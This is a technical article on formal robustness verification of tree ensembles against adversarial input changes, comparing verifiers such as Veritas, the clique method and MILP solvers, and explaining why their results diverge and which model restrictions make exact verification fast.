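| Allstate | 32% | 6% |

The number and depth of the trees strongly affect how many problems a verifier can solve. On Higgs, Veritas solved 75% of the problems with 25 trees but only 14% of those with 200. At depth 8 it solved 7.5%, and the clique method solved none.

The preprint also compares the gap between each program's upper and lower bounds. On three of the datasets, the gap was at most 50% of the upper bound in more than 95% of cases for Veritas, and in 3% to 11% for the clique method. The clique method has no lower bound on the highest total, so Devos and colleagues added one by summing the smallest value in each group. That sum is really a lower bound on the lowest total, so much of the clique method's reported gap comes from this addition. The addition doesn't affect the counts of exact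 solutions.

### Seven datasets with exact answers

For the 2021 conference version, Devos and colleagues compared both programs with a MILP on seven datasets, using the original code for the clique method. Each row of results covers the same number of inputs for all three programs, unlike some of the 2019 averages.

| Dataset | Inputs | MILP time | Clique bound ÷ r* | Clique time | Veritas bound ÷ r* | Veritas time |
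|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 500 | 37 s | 56.9% | 2.9 s | 99.2% | 0.5 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 900 | 85 s | 86.8% | 0.25 s | 90.8% | 6.5 s |
| HIGGS | 100 | 44 min | 46.3% | 2.9 s | 88.1% | 1.5 s |
| ijcnn1 | 500 | 9.3 s | 90.0% | 2.8 s | 99.5% | 0.3 s |
| MNIST | 900 | 30 s | 83.5% | 4.3 s | 85.5% | 2.2 s |
| webspam | 500 | 36 s | 68.5% | 1.2 s | 94.7% | 1.3 s |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 500 | 0.7 s | 91.7% | 0.07 s | 95.1% | 1.6 s |

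The conference version therefore supports the preprint's main result, that Veritas gives tighter bounds, but not its figure of 99%. On MNIST, with a larger model, the average radius from Veritas was 14.5% below r*. Veritas's advantage over the clique method was large on HIGGS and covtype but only two percentage points on MNIST. It was also slower overall, taking 2.7 hours in total compared with about 2.2 hours for the clique method, mainly because of Fashion-MNIST.

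A MILP solver can also stop early and return bounds, but the bounds stayed loose until just before the solver finished. The MILP runs took 114 hours in total, and stopping each one when its lower bound reached 80% of its upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes. Veritas came within 20% of r* on 82% of the inputs.

### Causes of different answers

The clique method has no random step, so it returns the same bound every time for the same model, input, settings and order of trees, apart from possible rounding differences between computers. Many of the causes below are therefore deterministic. The last column shows whether someone has observed the effect or only inferred it.

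| Cause | Same result on an identical rerun? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| merging settings (T and L) | yes | observed on trained models |
| order of the trees | yes | reasoning, from the four-tree example |
| starting range and number of binary-search steps | yes | reasoning |
| rounding, missing values and numbering of features | yes | problems documented for a MILP program |
| memory limit | usually | failures observed |
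| time limit | not always | documented for a MILP solver; reasoning for the clique method |
| choice of test inputs | only with the same inputs | observed |
| retraining | only with the same data, settings and random seed | differences observed, but with several causes at once |

Chen and colleagues varied T from 2 to 4 and L from 1 to 6 on a robust model of 20 trees for ijcnn1, and the bound rose towards r* as they added levels. Their main results use different settings for different models, such as T = 4 with one level for the robust HIGGS model and T = 2 with three levels for the robust covtype model. On that covtype model, the average radius was 0.032 with the simple sum, and 0.035 with the path calculation and one level fewer. Reproducing such a figure requires knowing T, L and the type of final calculation.

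In the four-tree example, where r* is 0.4, binary search on the range from 0 to 1 reports 0.3994 after ten steps and 0.375 after five. If the range is 0 to 0.8, the first test is at exactly 0.4 and succeeds, so the search reports 0.4. The verifier and its settings are the same in all three cases.

The MILP code that Chen, Zhang and colleagues released with *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) has known precision problems. It reads a text copy of the XGBoost model with at most eight digits per threshold, but two thresholds can be closer together than that. An altered input may then cross a threshold by so little that XGBoost still gives the right answer. Rounding the thresholds helps, but if they are rounded to 0.000001, the guard value (the margin by which an input must cross a threshold) has to be below 0.0000005. The original MILP's guard of 0.0001 could push an input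 past a neighbouring threshold too.

The data files can also cause errors. Their format leaves out zeros, and XGBoost treats the gaps as missing values unless the user writes the zeros back in. Some files, including those for HIGGS and cod-rna, may number features from 0 instead of 1, and the user has to tell the program so. A mistake here is more serious than a different choice of the merging settings T and L, which only make a bound looser or tighter. A program that reads the wrong feature can certify an input that isn't robust.

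**Memory.** On ten covtype inputs, Devos and colleagues ran the clique method with T = 2. Two levels took 0.43 seconds on average and three took 11 seconds, with no setting of L in between. With four levels, the program hit its 8 GB limit after 8.5 minutes and produced no result. A run's memory use depends on the model, the input and the settings, so a rerun should fail at about the same point. A computer with more memory might complete the fourth level. Veritas never used more than 150 MB in these experiments.

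A limit in seconds can give different results from run to run because the computer's speed varies with whatever else it is doing. Gurobi, which makes a widely used MILP solver of the same name, says the solver repeats its results exactly on the same computer with the same version and inputs, even with several threads. But it warns that results can differ under a time limit, and that reordering the variables or rounding the coefficients may also change them. If the solver finishes, r* must be the same to within the solver's tolerance. If it doesn't finish, the order of the variables may determine whether an input is reported as "robust" or "undecided".

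Limiting the verifier's work instead of its time avoids the problem on a given computer. Gurobi's *WorkLimit* setting stops the solver at exactly the same point on every run, and one unit of work corresponds very roughly to a second on a single thread. Fixing the number of levels in the clique method, or the number of expansions in Veritas, has the same effect.

A time limit could change the clique method's answers on slow inputs. On ijcnn1, the method took an average of 2.8 seconds per input, with a standard deviation of 25.9 seconds, so a few inputs must have taken far longer than the rest. A 10-second limit would cut off those inputs and leave most others unaffected. For Veritas, the standard deviation was 0.07 seconds. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Devos and colleagues report repeated runs on the same inputs, so it is unknown how often a time limit changes the clique method's answer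 in practice.

A verifier's result depends on which inputs are tested. If a verifier can prove 78% of all inputs robust, the percentage it proves in a random sample has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points with 50 inputs and about 2 points with 500. A random sample is repeatable if the authors publish the list of inputs or the random seed. Chen and colleagues' MILP program lets the user choose a starting point in the test file and a number of inputs, so two users who choose different blocks will report different averages.

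For the conference version, Devos and colleagues trained new models with the same numbers of trees and the same depths as in 2019, but chose the learning rate themselves. The average r* on covtype was 0.008, compared with 0.028 for the standard model in 2019. On MNIST it was 10.4 pixel levels, or about 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.011. So two models with the same number of trees and the same depth can differ almost fourfold in robustness, although different test inputs may explain part of the difference.

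The tightness of the clique bound also changed, falling from 79% of r* in 2019 to 46% on HIGGS and from 79% to 57% on covtype, but it stayed about the same on webspam (66% and 68.5%). The models, the inputs and possibly the merging settings all changed at once, so these figures can't show how much each contributed. They show that a ratio measured on one model may not hold for another with the same number and depth of trees, and they don't suggest an error in either study.

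### How a time limit can mislead the binary search

With a fixed number of levels, the clique method's bound never falls as ε grows, so every unresolved ε is larger than every safe ε. The binary search relies on this ordering.

The same is true of the basic version of Veritas with a fixed number of expansions and a fixed order of trees. To bring the bound down to a given value, the search has to expand every state that scores above that value. A larger ball keeps all those states, can only raise their scores, and may add new ones. With the same number of expansions, the bound at a larger ε therefore can't be below the bound at a smaller ε.

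On a computer that always runs at the same speed, a time limit would not change this, because a larger ball also takes more work per level or expansion. The order breaks when the speed varies between tests. Suppose the clique method runs on the four-tree example with the trees in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 and T = 2. It merges all four trees and gives the exact answer after two levels, but if it stops after one, every ε above 0.1 is left unresolved. The time limit normally allows two levels, but in one of two runs another program slows the computer during the second test.

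| Test | Undisturbed run | Disturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5: unresolved | 0.5: unresolved |
| 2 | 0.25: safe | 0.25: unresolved, after only one level |
| 3 | 0.375: safe | 0.125: safe |
| 4 | 0.4375: unresolved | 0.1875: safe |
| Radius after ten tests | 0.399 | 0.249 |

In the disturbed run, the search never returns to values above 0.25, although it could have proved 0.375 safe in the time allowed. The other eight tests only bring the answer closer to 0.25. An interruption near the end of the search would have lowered the answer much less, because the range is narrow by then. A slower computer that never got past the first level would report 0.1.

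All three radii are valid lower bounds because each was proved safe. A proof at a larger ε also covers every smaller one, so a later proof at ε = 0.375 would settle the unresolved result at 0.25. The 195 MNIST searches in which the two programs diverged show the same mechanism in real data, but there the unresolved result came from a looser method rather than a slower computer.

Even at constant speed, a MILP solver could time out at ε = 0.25 and still prove ε = 0.3 safe, because each ε gives it a slightly different problem and it may branch in a different order. For any of these verifiers, a safeguard that takes little extra computation is to repeat the test at the smallest unresolved ε with a longer time limit, and to continue the search upwards if the test succeeds.

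## Counterexamples: when two verifiers answer different questions

A longer time limit can settle a disagreement only if both verifiers answer the same question about the same model. For example, in a model with more than two classes, one verifier may test whether any wrong answer is possible while the other tests for one particular wrong answer. Both can run to the end and still disagree.

### From many classes to pairs

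A model with many classes gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Most verifiers for tree ensembles work on a single total whose sign decides between two classes, so researchers compare two classes at a time. For classes a and b, they build a new ensemble whose output is a's score minus b's. In a random forest, each leaf holds one number per class, so the new ensemble keeps the same trees and replaces each leaf's numbers with a's number minus b's. Boosted models have a separate group of trees for each class, so the new ensemble combines a's trees with b's trees and flips the signs of b's leaf values.

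Devos and colleagues (2024) prove that these pairwise tests can't always determine whether an attacker can make the model predict a particular class. The model predicts class 0 only if class 0 outscores every rival on the same input, but the pairwise tests search for a separate input for each rival.

### A forest that never predicts class 0

Their counterexample is a forest of three trees that uses a person's age, height and body mass index (BMI). Each leaf holds counts for classes 0, 1 and 2.

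- Tree 1 gives (5, 2, 4) if age is below 40, and (5, 18, 12) otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives (2, 3, 13) if height is below 200. Otherwise it gives (3, 17, 3) if age is below 50, and (5, 0, 0) if age is 50 or more.
- Tree 3 gives (8, 1, 1) if BMI is below 28. Otherwise it gives (1, 2, 13) if height is below 200, and (1, 17, 2) if height is 200 or more.

Only ten combinations of leaves are possible:

| Age | Height | BMI | Total counts | Class 0 outscores |
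|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 40 | below 200 | below 28 | (15, 6, 18) | class 1 |
| below 40 | below 200 | 28 or more | (8, 7, 30) | class 1 |
| below 40 | 200 or more | below 28 | (16, 20, 8) | class 2 |
| below 40 | 200 or more | 28 or more | (9, 36, 9) | neither |
| 40 or more | below 200 | below 28 | (15, 22, 26) | neither |
| 40 or more | below 200 | 28 or more | (8, 23, 38) | neither |
| 40 to below 50 | 200 or more | below 28 | (16, 36, 16) | neither |
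| 40 to below 50 | 200 or more | 28 or more | (9, 52, 17) | neither |
| 50 or more | 200 or more | below 28 | (18, 19, 13) | class 2 |
| 50 or more | 200 or more | 28 or more | (11, 35, 14) | neither |

Class 0 outscores class 1 only at heights below 200, and it outscores class 2 only at heights of 200 or more. The forest therefore never predicts class 0, although both pairwise tests succeed.

Devos and colleagues then lower three of the class 1 counts by 2 each: the 18 in tree 1 and the 17s in trees 2 and 3. Both pairwise tests still succeed, and the search program Veritas returns the same two inputs as before, neither of which gets class 0. But a person aged 51 with a height of 204 and a BMI of 20 now gets (18, 17, 13), which is class 0. The pairwise results alone therefore cannot distinguish the two forests.

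A failed pairwise test is conclusive, because if class 0 can't outscore class 1 anywhere in the ball, the model can't predict class 0 there. The pairwise method can therefore leave a safe input unresolved, but it can't falsely prove that an input is safe. An error arises only if someone treats success in every pair as proof of an attack.

### Searching all classes at once

Devos and colleagues fixed the problem by changing how Veritas scores a partial combination of leaves. The new score is an upper limit on class 0's lead. Veritas finds the lowest total that each rival can still reach, then subtracts the largest of these from the highest total that class 0 can still reach.

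Before the search picks any leaf in the original forest, class 0 can reach at most 5 + 5 + 8 = 18. Class 1 gets at least 3 and class 2 at least 5, so the lead is at most 13. If the search then splits on tree 2, the limits are:

| Leaf of tree 2 | Class 0, at most | Class 1, at least | Class 2, at least | Lead of class 0, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 13) | 15 | 6 | 18 | −3 |
| (3, 17, 3) | 16 | 20 | 8 | −4 |
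| (5, 0, 0) | 18 | 19 | 13 | −1 |

All three leads are negative, so a single expansion proves that no input gets class 0.

For boosted trees, this joint search is slower because it uses the trees of every class, while checking a pair of classes uses only the trees of those two. On MNIST digits, the joint search took 0.84 seconds per problem on average, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for all the pairs together. In a forest, both approaches use the same trees, and on a dataset of letters the joint search was faster (0.02 seconds against 0.21).

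Replacing Veritas with an exact solver would not help if the solver received the same pairs. Devos et al. note that the MILP of Kantchelian et al. would give the same results. A MILP could answer the full question if it had one constraint for each rival, all applied to the same altered input.

### How often the pairs are inconclusive

The experiment covered one synthetic dataset and six real ones. For each of four train-test splits, Devos and colleagues picked 500 correctly classified test inputs per dataset and tried to get each one misclassified as every other class, for a total of 136,000 problems. They kept the models small enough that no search timed out.

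A problem counted as inconclusive if every pairwise test succeeded but none of the inputs found was assigned the target class. The joint search then determined whether an attack existed. The table shows the share of problems on the real datasets that were inconclusive.

| Dataset | Classes | Boosted trees: attack exists | Boosted trees: no attack | Forest: attack exists | Forest: no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
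| wine | 7 | 6% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| bean | 7 | 6% | 1% | 4% | 16% |
| MNIST | 10 | 9% | 0% | 11% | 7% |
| letter | 26 | 14% | 16% | 5% | 21% |
| pendigits | 10 | 8% | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| sensorless | 11 | 10% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

In total, 7% to 30% of problems were inconclusive for boosted trees and 9% to 27% for forests. On the synthetic dataset, which has two features and four classes, the figures were 1.8% for boosted trees and 5.3% for forests.

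The "no attack" columns show how often someone would report a nonexistent attack by treating success in every pair as proof of one. The "attack exists" columns depend partly on which inputs the solver happens to return. A pairwise search may return any input on which the target class outscores one rival, and sometimes the model also classifies that input as the target class. A different exact solver would get the same result on each pairwise test, but it might return different inputs and so leave a different number of problems inconclusive.

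### Any misclassification is a different question

Devos and colleagues also make the broader claim that the usual way of checking robustness in multiclass tree ensembles gives incorrect results in 7% to 30% of cases. But their experiment tested only attacks aimed at a chosen class. In ordinary robustness verification, an attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, and the pairwise method is correct for that problem.

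An altered input is misclassified as soon as one rival outscores the true class y. It doesn't matter whether that rival wins or a third class scores higher still, because the model no longer predicts y. Ties aside, if r(y, c) is the smallest change that makes class c outscore y, then

r* = min { r(y, c) : c ≠ y }.

Chen and colleagues use this rule in their 2019 paper. The rule also works with fast bounds, since the smallest of several lower bounds can't exceed the smallest of the true values.

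For example, suppose the three-tree forest correctly predicts class 2 for a person of age 32, height 175 and BMI 20. With distance measured in the features' own units, the smallest change that makes class 0 outscore class 2 is an increase in height of 25, to 200. The forest then predicts class 1, which is still a misclassification, so r* = 25. But no change to the features makes the forest predict class 0.

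Chen and colleagues call c the attack's target class, which can mislead because their radius for a pair is the distance at which c overtakes the true class. For an attack that has to end in class c, that distance is only a lower bound. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) considers only two classes because any many-class problem can be encoded as several two-class ones. That encoding is enough for ordinary robustness, but an attack that has to end in a chosen class must satisfy all the comparisons at once.

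Devos and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, no earlier approach could reason about more than two classes at once. That claim seems too strong. The verifier VoTE, described in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, works with trees that output a vector, so it can compare all the class scores in a region together. An earlier paper by Devos, Meert and Davis, *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020), also presents a solver-based method for attacks that change the label to a specific value.

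Verifiers can also answer different questions about one-versus-rest models, where each class has its own two-class model and the prediction is the class with the highest score. Gerlach and colleagues used such models for several training methods on a three-class wine dataset. Suppose a change lowers the true class's score from 2 to −0.5 while both rivals stay at −1. A verifier that checks only the true class's model would report a flipped sign, but the combined model still predicts the true class because −0.5 is still the highest score.

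### Whether a wrong prediction can count as robust

Papers also differ in how they treat inputs that the model misclassifies before any change. Calzavara and colleagues call a model stable on an input if no allowed change alters its prediction, and robust if the prediction is also correct. A model that always predicts the same class is stable on every input but has no predictive value.

Take ten test inputs, of which the model classifies eight correctly. Six of the eight stay correct under every allowed change, and the two misclassified inputs keep their wrong labels. Three published definitions then give three results:

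| Source | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2019) | no input in the ball gets a label other than the correct one | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Devos and colleagues (2024) | share of correctly classified inputs with no adversarial example | 6 of 8, or 75% |
| Gerlach and colleagues (2025) | the prediction stays the same | 8 of 10, or 80% |

Multiplying the 75% by the ordinary accuracy of 80% gives the 60%. Converting the 80% requires knowing how many misclassified inputs are stable.

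The code used by Gerlach and colleagues is probably stricter than their definition and counts only correct predictions. Under the definition, stable mistakes could push adversarial accuracy above ordinary accuracy, but this never happens in their main results. They also calculate an attack's success rate as 1 minus the ratio of adversarial to ordinary accuracy, which would be negative if adversarial accuracy were higher.

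The same choice affects an average radius. If the eight correctly classified inputs have an average r* of 0.05, including the two misclassified inputs with r* = 0 lowers the average to 0.04.

### Thresholds and ties

Chen and colleagues send an input to the left branch if its feature is at most the threshold, and their ball includes its edge. Devos and colleagues use "less than" for both. For the loan applicant from the earlier examples, whose debt is 0.50, this matters at exactly ε = 0.30:

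| Condition for the +2 leaf of tree A | Changes of at most 0.30 | Changes of less than 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| debt below 0.80 | not robust | robust |
| debt of at most 0.80 | robust | robust |

All four versions put the boundary at 0.30 and give the same answer at any other ε. When an input must move strictly past a threshold, Calzavara and colleagues add a tiny amount to the distance, much like the guard value in the MILP.

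With whole-number features, two verifiers' results can differ by a full unit. If a model approves applicants with fewer than three late payments, one more late payment is enough to reject someone who has two. A verifier that treats the rule as "at most three" calculates that rejection takes two more, so it wrongly certifies that a change of one would not alter the decision.

This kind of mismatch has occurred in practice. Part of a program that converts tree models to PyTorch, a machine-learning library, always used "less than" for comparisons. *Fix several numerical precision issues in tree-based models* (Nakandala and Interlandi, 2021) replaced it with a choice of four comparisons and made "less than or equal to" the default.

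Even two programs that use the same definitions can disagree at the edge of the ball because of rounding. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.5 + 0.3 gives exactly the stored value of 0.8, but 0.8 − 0.5 gives slightly more than the stored value of 0.3. A verifier that calculates the edge of the ball would therefore place a debt of 0.80 inside it, while one that calculates the distance to the leaf would place the same debt just outside.

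Ties can cause similar disagreements. Suppose four trees each vote +1 or −1, all four vote +1 for an input, and the attacker can flip two votes. The total falls to zero. If the model needs a total above zero to predict the positive class, the attack succeeds, but a verifier that checks only for totals below zero would report the input as robust. Calzavara and colleagues avoid ties by using an odd number of trees. With many classes, the model may resolve a tie by picking the first class in its list, so each pairwise test has to follow the same rule. Ties are common in voting forests with an even number of trees and rare in boosted models, whose leaves hold many different decimal values.

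### Which altered inputs are possible

Suppose the lender considers only applications with a debt of at most 0.70. The ensemble rejects the loan applicant only if the debt is at least 0.80, so no change that the lender's rule allows can lead to rejection. A verifier that includes the rule would report the applicant as robust at every ε, while one without it would report r* = 0.30. A robustness proof made without the rule still holds with it, because the rule only removes possible inputs, but an attack found without the rule may rely on an input that the rule excludes.

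Limiting inputs to the range of the training data, such as 0 to 1, rarely matters for trees. Training normally places thresholds between observed values, so a value outside the range leads to the same leaves as the nearest value inside it. Fixing some features or adding rules that link several features matters more. The treatment of missing values can also matter. In the notes to their MILP program, Chen, Zhang and colleagues advise against letting an attack alter a missing feature, because the size of a change from "missing" to a number is not clearly defined.

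Whole-number features can make a verifier's reported distance too small even when it handles the threshold correctly. If a split lies at 2.5 late payments and the applicant has two, a verifier that allows fractions reports a distance of 0.5, but the smallest real change is 1. The 0.5 is still a valid lower bound, but an altered application with 2.6 late payments is not a real attack because the count must be a whole number.

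Categories have no natural distance between them. Gerlach and colleagues number them in order, and acknowledge that this puts categories that could all be equally far apart on a line. If the list is "employed, self-employed, retired, unemployed", a change of 1 can turn "employed" into "self-employed" but not into "unemployed". A different order would change which attacks are possible. If each category instead gets its own yes/no feature, an attacker under the ℓ∞ norm can switch to any category at ε = 1 and to none below that. The verifier then also needs a rule that exactly one of these features is "yes", or it may allow an applicant who is both retired and unemployed.

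### Rounding in an exported model

Verifiers often work on an exported copy of a model. For most models, a little rounding changes the output only slightly, but in a tree it can send an input down another branch. *Issues when switching to float*, from the documentation for the common model-exchange format ONNX, shows this with an example designed to fail. The example rescales whole-number features of very different sizes, trains a regression tree of depth 10 on them, and exports the model from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers. The two models' predictions differed by as much as 191, and the largest relative difference was more than 400%. Rescaling in 64 bits and rounding only just before the tree reduced the largest difference to 0.00002.

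The comparison between the input and the threshold can also differ. According to *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX*, the machine-learning library scikit-learn rounds the input to 32 bits before comparing it with the threshold, while ONNX compares two numbers of the same type. Suppose the input is 0.8 and the rule is "at most 0.8", with the threshold stored in 64 bits. Rounding the input to 32 bits makes it about 0.80000001, so it fails the rule. If both numbers have 32 bits, they are equal and the input satisfies the rule.

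Rounding can also affect the sum. In exact arithmetic the order of the trees doesn't matter, but in 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.6 from left to right gives a total just above zero, while adding them in the order 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.6 gives exactly zero. If a model's prediction depends on whether the total is above zero, the two orders give different predictions. To avoid such differences, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* has VoTE use the model's own precision and order of operations. VoTE adds up the trees' outputs and then divides by the number of trees, but the paper notes that other libraries may divide each output first.

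Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that, because of an export problem, some altered inputs from their MILP program did not change XGBoost's prediction as intended. They therefore wrote a separate prediction function that reads the exported text file. An attack that succeeds against this function works on the exported copy but may fail on the original model. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) similarly argues that a deployed neural network is a different mathematical object from the theoretical one, so exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help unless the deployed network uses it too.

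### An order of checks

When two verifiers disagree on one input, it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work.

1. Confirm that the answers conflict. "Robust" from one program and "unresolved" from the other is ordinary looseness, while "robust" and "not robust" is a conflict.
2. Run the original input through the deployed model and compare its scores with those that each verifier calculates. A difference suggests a missing base score, wrongly numbered features, mishandled missing values or a different model file.
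3. Compare the two questions: any wrong class or a chosen one, whether the original prediction has to be correct, and the norm, ε, feature scale and allowed values.
4. Run the altered input from the "not robust" result through the deployed model. If the model gets it wrong and both sets of rules allow it, the proof of robustness is false for that model. If the model gets it right, check the thresholds, ties and rounding in the program that produced it.
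5. Repeat both tests at a slightly smaller and a slightly larger ε, such as 0.299 and 0.301. If the programs agree at both, they probably differ only in how they treat the boundary.
6. If they still disagree, remove trees from the model for as long as the disagreement lasts. Once only a few trees remain, list every possible combination of leaves and work out the correct answer by hand.

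## Models built so that exact verification is fast

People can work out the correct answer by hand only for a tiny model. Larger ensembles need an exact verifier, but unless P = NP, no exact verifier can finish quickly on every ensemble. Some researchers therefore restrict the model so that the exact answer is quick to compute. One restriction limits every tree to a single split, and another keeps the thresholds of different trees far apart.

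### One split per tree

A tree with one split, or stump, tests only one feature. One can therefore sort the stumps of an ensemble into groups, one per feature, and write the total as a sum of functions Fⱼ, where Fⱼ adds up the stumps that test feature j. Under the ℓ∞ norm, changing one feature leaves the attacker just as free to change the others. The lowest total in the ball is therefore the sum of the lowest values of the groups:

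min F(x′) = Σⱼ min { Fⱼ(x′ⱼ) : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε }

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples replaces the two trees with three stumps:

- Stump 1 gives −1 if income is below 0.45, and +2 otherwise.
- Stump 2 gives +2 if income is below 0.58, and −1 otherwise.
- Stump 3 gives +1 if debt is below 0.80, and −2 otherwise.

The applicant with income 0.50 and debt 0.50 gets a total of +5. At ε = 0.1, both features can take any value from 0.40 to 0.60:

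| Feature | Values within reach | Sum of the stumps that test it |
|---|---|---|
| income | 0.40 to below 0.45 | −1 + 2 = +1 |
| income | 0.45 to below 0.58 | +2 + 2 = +4 |
| income | 0.58 to 0.60 | +2 − 1 = +1 |
| debt | 0.40 to 0.60 | +1 |

The lowest possible total is 1 + 1 = 2, so the applicant is safe. Adding up each stump's worst output would give −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which proves nothing because that total would require an income that is both below 0.45 and at least 0.58.

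For each feature, the program sorts the thresholds and goes through them in order, updating the sum at each. Sorting takes the most time, so Andriushchenko and Hein get the exact answer for T stumps in O(T log T) time. They can also find the smallest harmful change this way. For the applicant, r* is 0.30, where debt reaches 0.80 and a simultaneous change in income brings the total down to −1.

For stumps with ordinary training, the stump-by-stump bound overstated the exact robust error by at most 2.1 percentage points across eight datasets, and it matched the exact value on five of them. However, some of these models were so fragile that the bound could not overstate their error by much. On MNIST 2 vs. 6, for example, the exact robust error was 99.9% at ε = 0.3.

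When the exact calculation is fast, the training algorithm can also minimise the true worst-case loss. On breast cancer data, training this way reduced the robust error at ε = 0.3 from 98.5% to 10.9%, while the ordinary error rose from 2.9% to 5.1%.

The restriction to stumps makes a model less expressive, since the effect of debt on the score can't depend on income. Andriushchenko and Hein also trained robust trees of depth 4 and computed their exact robust error with a MILP. It was lower than the error of robust stumps on seven of the eight datasets. On MNIST 2 vs. 6, it was 3.8% for the trees and 9.1% for the better of two stump models. The exception was the diabetes dataset, where it was 35.7% for the trees and 31.8% for the better stumps.

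Under other norms, the features cannot be handled entirely separately. For the ℓ₀ norm, the ranking of features by Wang and colleagues still gives the exact answer, in O(T + d log d) time for d features. Changing only the applicant's income lowers the total by at most 3, to +2, and the same is true of changing only the debt. Changing both can lower it to −1. Under the ℓ₁ norm, the smallest harmful change to the application has size just over 0.35, with 0.05 in income and 0.30 in debt. With many features, choosing the changes under this norm is again the knapsack problem, so exact verification is NP-complete.

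### Keeping thresholds apart

Calzavara and colleagues allow deeper trees but restrict where they may split. They call an ensemble large-spread for a given ε if any two thresholds that different trees use for the same feature are more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within the same tree can be any distance apart.

An attacker can move a feature anywhere from x − ε to x + ε, an interval of width 2ε. Two thresholds more than 2ε apart can't both lie in that interval. If different trees' thresholds on the same feature are always that far apart, each feature can affect the path through at most one tree for any given input, and an attack on one tree doesn't affect an attack on another.

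In the original two-tree loan model, the income thresholds are 0.45 in tree A and 0.58 in tree B, and only tree A tests debt. The income thresholds are 0.13 apart, so the model is large-spread for any ε below 0.065. At ε = 0.06, the applicant with income 0.50 can cross the first threshold but not the second. Adding the worst reachable leaf of each tree gives −1 + 2 = +1, which is the exact minimum. At ε = 0.1, the applicant can cross either threshold, and the same calculation gives a result below the exact minimum, as in the earlier example.

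The spacing limits how many trees can use a feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, 34 thresholds from different trees fit at ε = 0.015, but only two fit at ε = 0.3, the size that Andriushchenko and Hein use for MNIST digits. The MNIST experiments with large-spread ensembles use an ε of at most 0.03 under the ℓ∞ norm. Under the ℓ₀ norm, an attacker can set a changed feature to any value, so no gap is wide enough and two trees can't share a feature.

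### Verifying a vote

The 2023 method of Calzavara and colleagues covers forests that take a majority vote among an odd number of trees, m. For a correctly classified input, their program CARVE works as follows:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change within ε that makes it vote for the wrong class, if there is one.
2. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees can be flipped, the input is robust.
3. Otherwise, sort the sizes of these changes and combine the (m + 1)/2 smallest. The input is robust exactly when the combined size is above ε.

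The first step goes through all N nodes once and the sort takes O(m log m) time, so the whole procedure takes O(N + m log m).

Because the changes affect different features, their combined size is easy to calculate. It is the largest of them under ℓ∞, their sum under ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, and the square root of the sum of their squares under ℓ₂. Suppose a forest has three trees, where one flips with a change of 0.04, another with 0.05, and the third can't be flipped. The attacker needs two votes, so both of the first two trees must flip. The combined size is 0.05 under ℓ∞, about 0.064 under ℓ₂ and 0.09 under ℓ₁, so at ε = 0.08 the input is robust only under ℓ₁.

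To prove that the procedure is exact, Calzavara and colleagues show that no successful attack can be smaller than the one it constructs, and that this attack works. Any change that flips a majority contains a separate part for each flipped tree, and each part is at least as large as the smallest change that flips that tree. Adding the smallest changes together flips all the chosen trees, because none of the changes crosses a threshold in another tree.

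Both halves depend on the spacing, which CARVE assumes. On an ordinary forest, the procedure would still be sound under ℓ∞, since it could only overestimate how many trees an attacker can flip at once, but under ℓ₁ it could certify a fragile input as robust. For example, if two trees share a threshold, a single change of 0.05 flips both, but the program would count it twice and get 0.10. The user should therefore check the spacing first, which only requires sorting the thresholds on each feature.

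Boosted stumps were already known in 2019 to be verifiable in polynomial time under ℓ∞. Calzavara and colleagues believe they are the first to identify a class of tree ensembles with this property, but their advance is to cover deeper trees and other norms.

### The attacker's choice in a boosted ensemble

In a vote, every tree counts equally, so the attacker picks the trees that are easiest to flip. In a boosted ensemble, some trees influence the total much more than others, and the influential ones may be hard to change. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the method to this case. For each leaf the attacker can reach, it calculates the adversarial gain, which is how far the tree's output moves towards the wrong class if the input lands there. The attacker picks at most one new leaf per tree to maximize the total gain, using changes whose combined size is at most ε.

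Take a large-spread ensemble with a correct total of +9 and four trees that an attacker can influence:

| Tree | Gain | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

Under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.1, the attacker can make all four changes, for a gain of 16.5. The verifier only has to pick the best leaf of each tree, which takes O(N) time. This is the tree-by-tree bound from the earlier sections, and the spacing makes it exact.

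Under ℓ₁, the four changes together would exceed the allowance of 0.1. An attacker who starts with the most influential tree can make the changes for trees 1 and 4, for a gain of 7. One who starts with the smallest change can make those for trees 4 and 2, for a gain of 6. Neither gain is enough to flip the prediction, but the changes for trees 2 and 3 total exactly 0.1 and give a gain of 9.5, which is enough.

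To find the best selection, the verifier goes through the trees one by one and keeps a table of the highest gain for each amount of the allowance used. Under ℓ₀, the amounts are whole numbers of features, so the table stays small. Under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the verifier first converts the distances to whole numbers, and the table grows with the number of decimal places kept. Rounding the distances down and the allowance up can save time and keeps the method sound, but the verifier may then fail to certify some robust inputs.

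No method can avoid this difficulty entirely unless P = NP. The proof for ℓ₁ starts from the subset-sum problem and gives each integer s its own stump and feature. Changing that feature by about s yields a gain of s. If the attacker can change the features by at most G in total and needs a gain of G, an attack exists exactly when some of the integers add up to G. Since no two stumps share a feature, the ensemble is large-spread for any ε.

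| Model | ℓ∞ | ℓ₀ | ℓ₁, ℓ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| boosted stumps | O(T log T) | O(T + d log d) | NP-complete |
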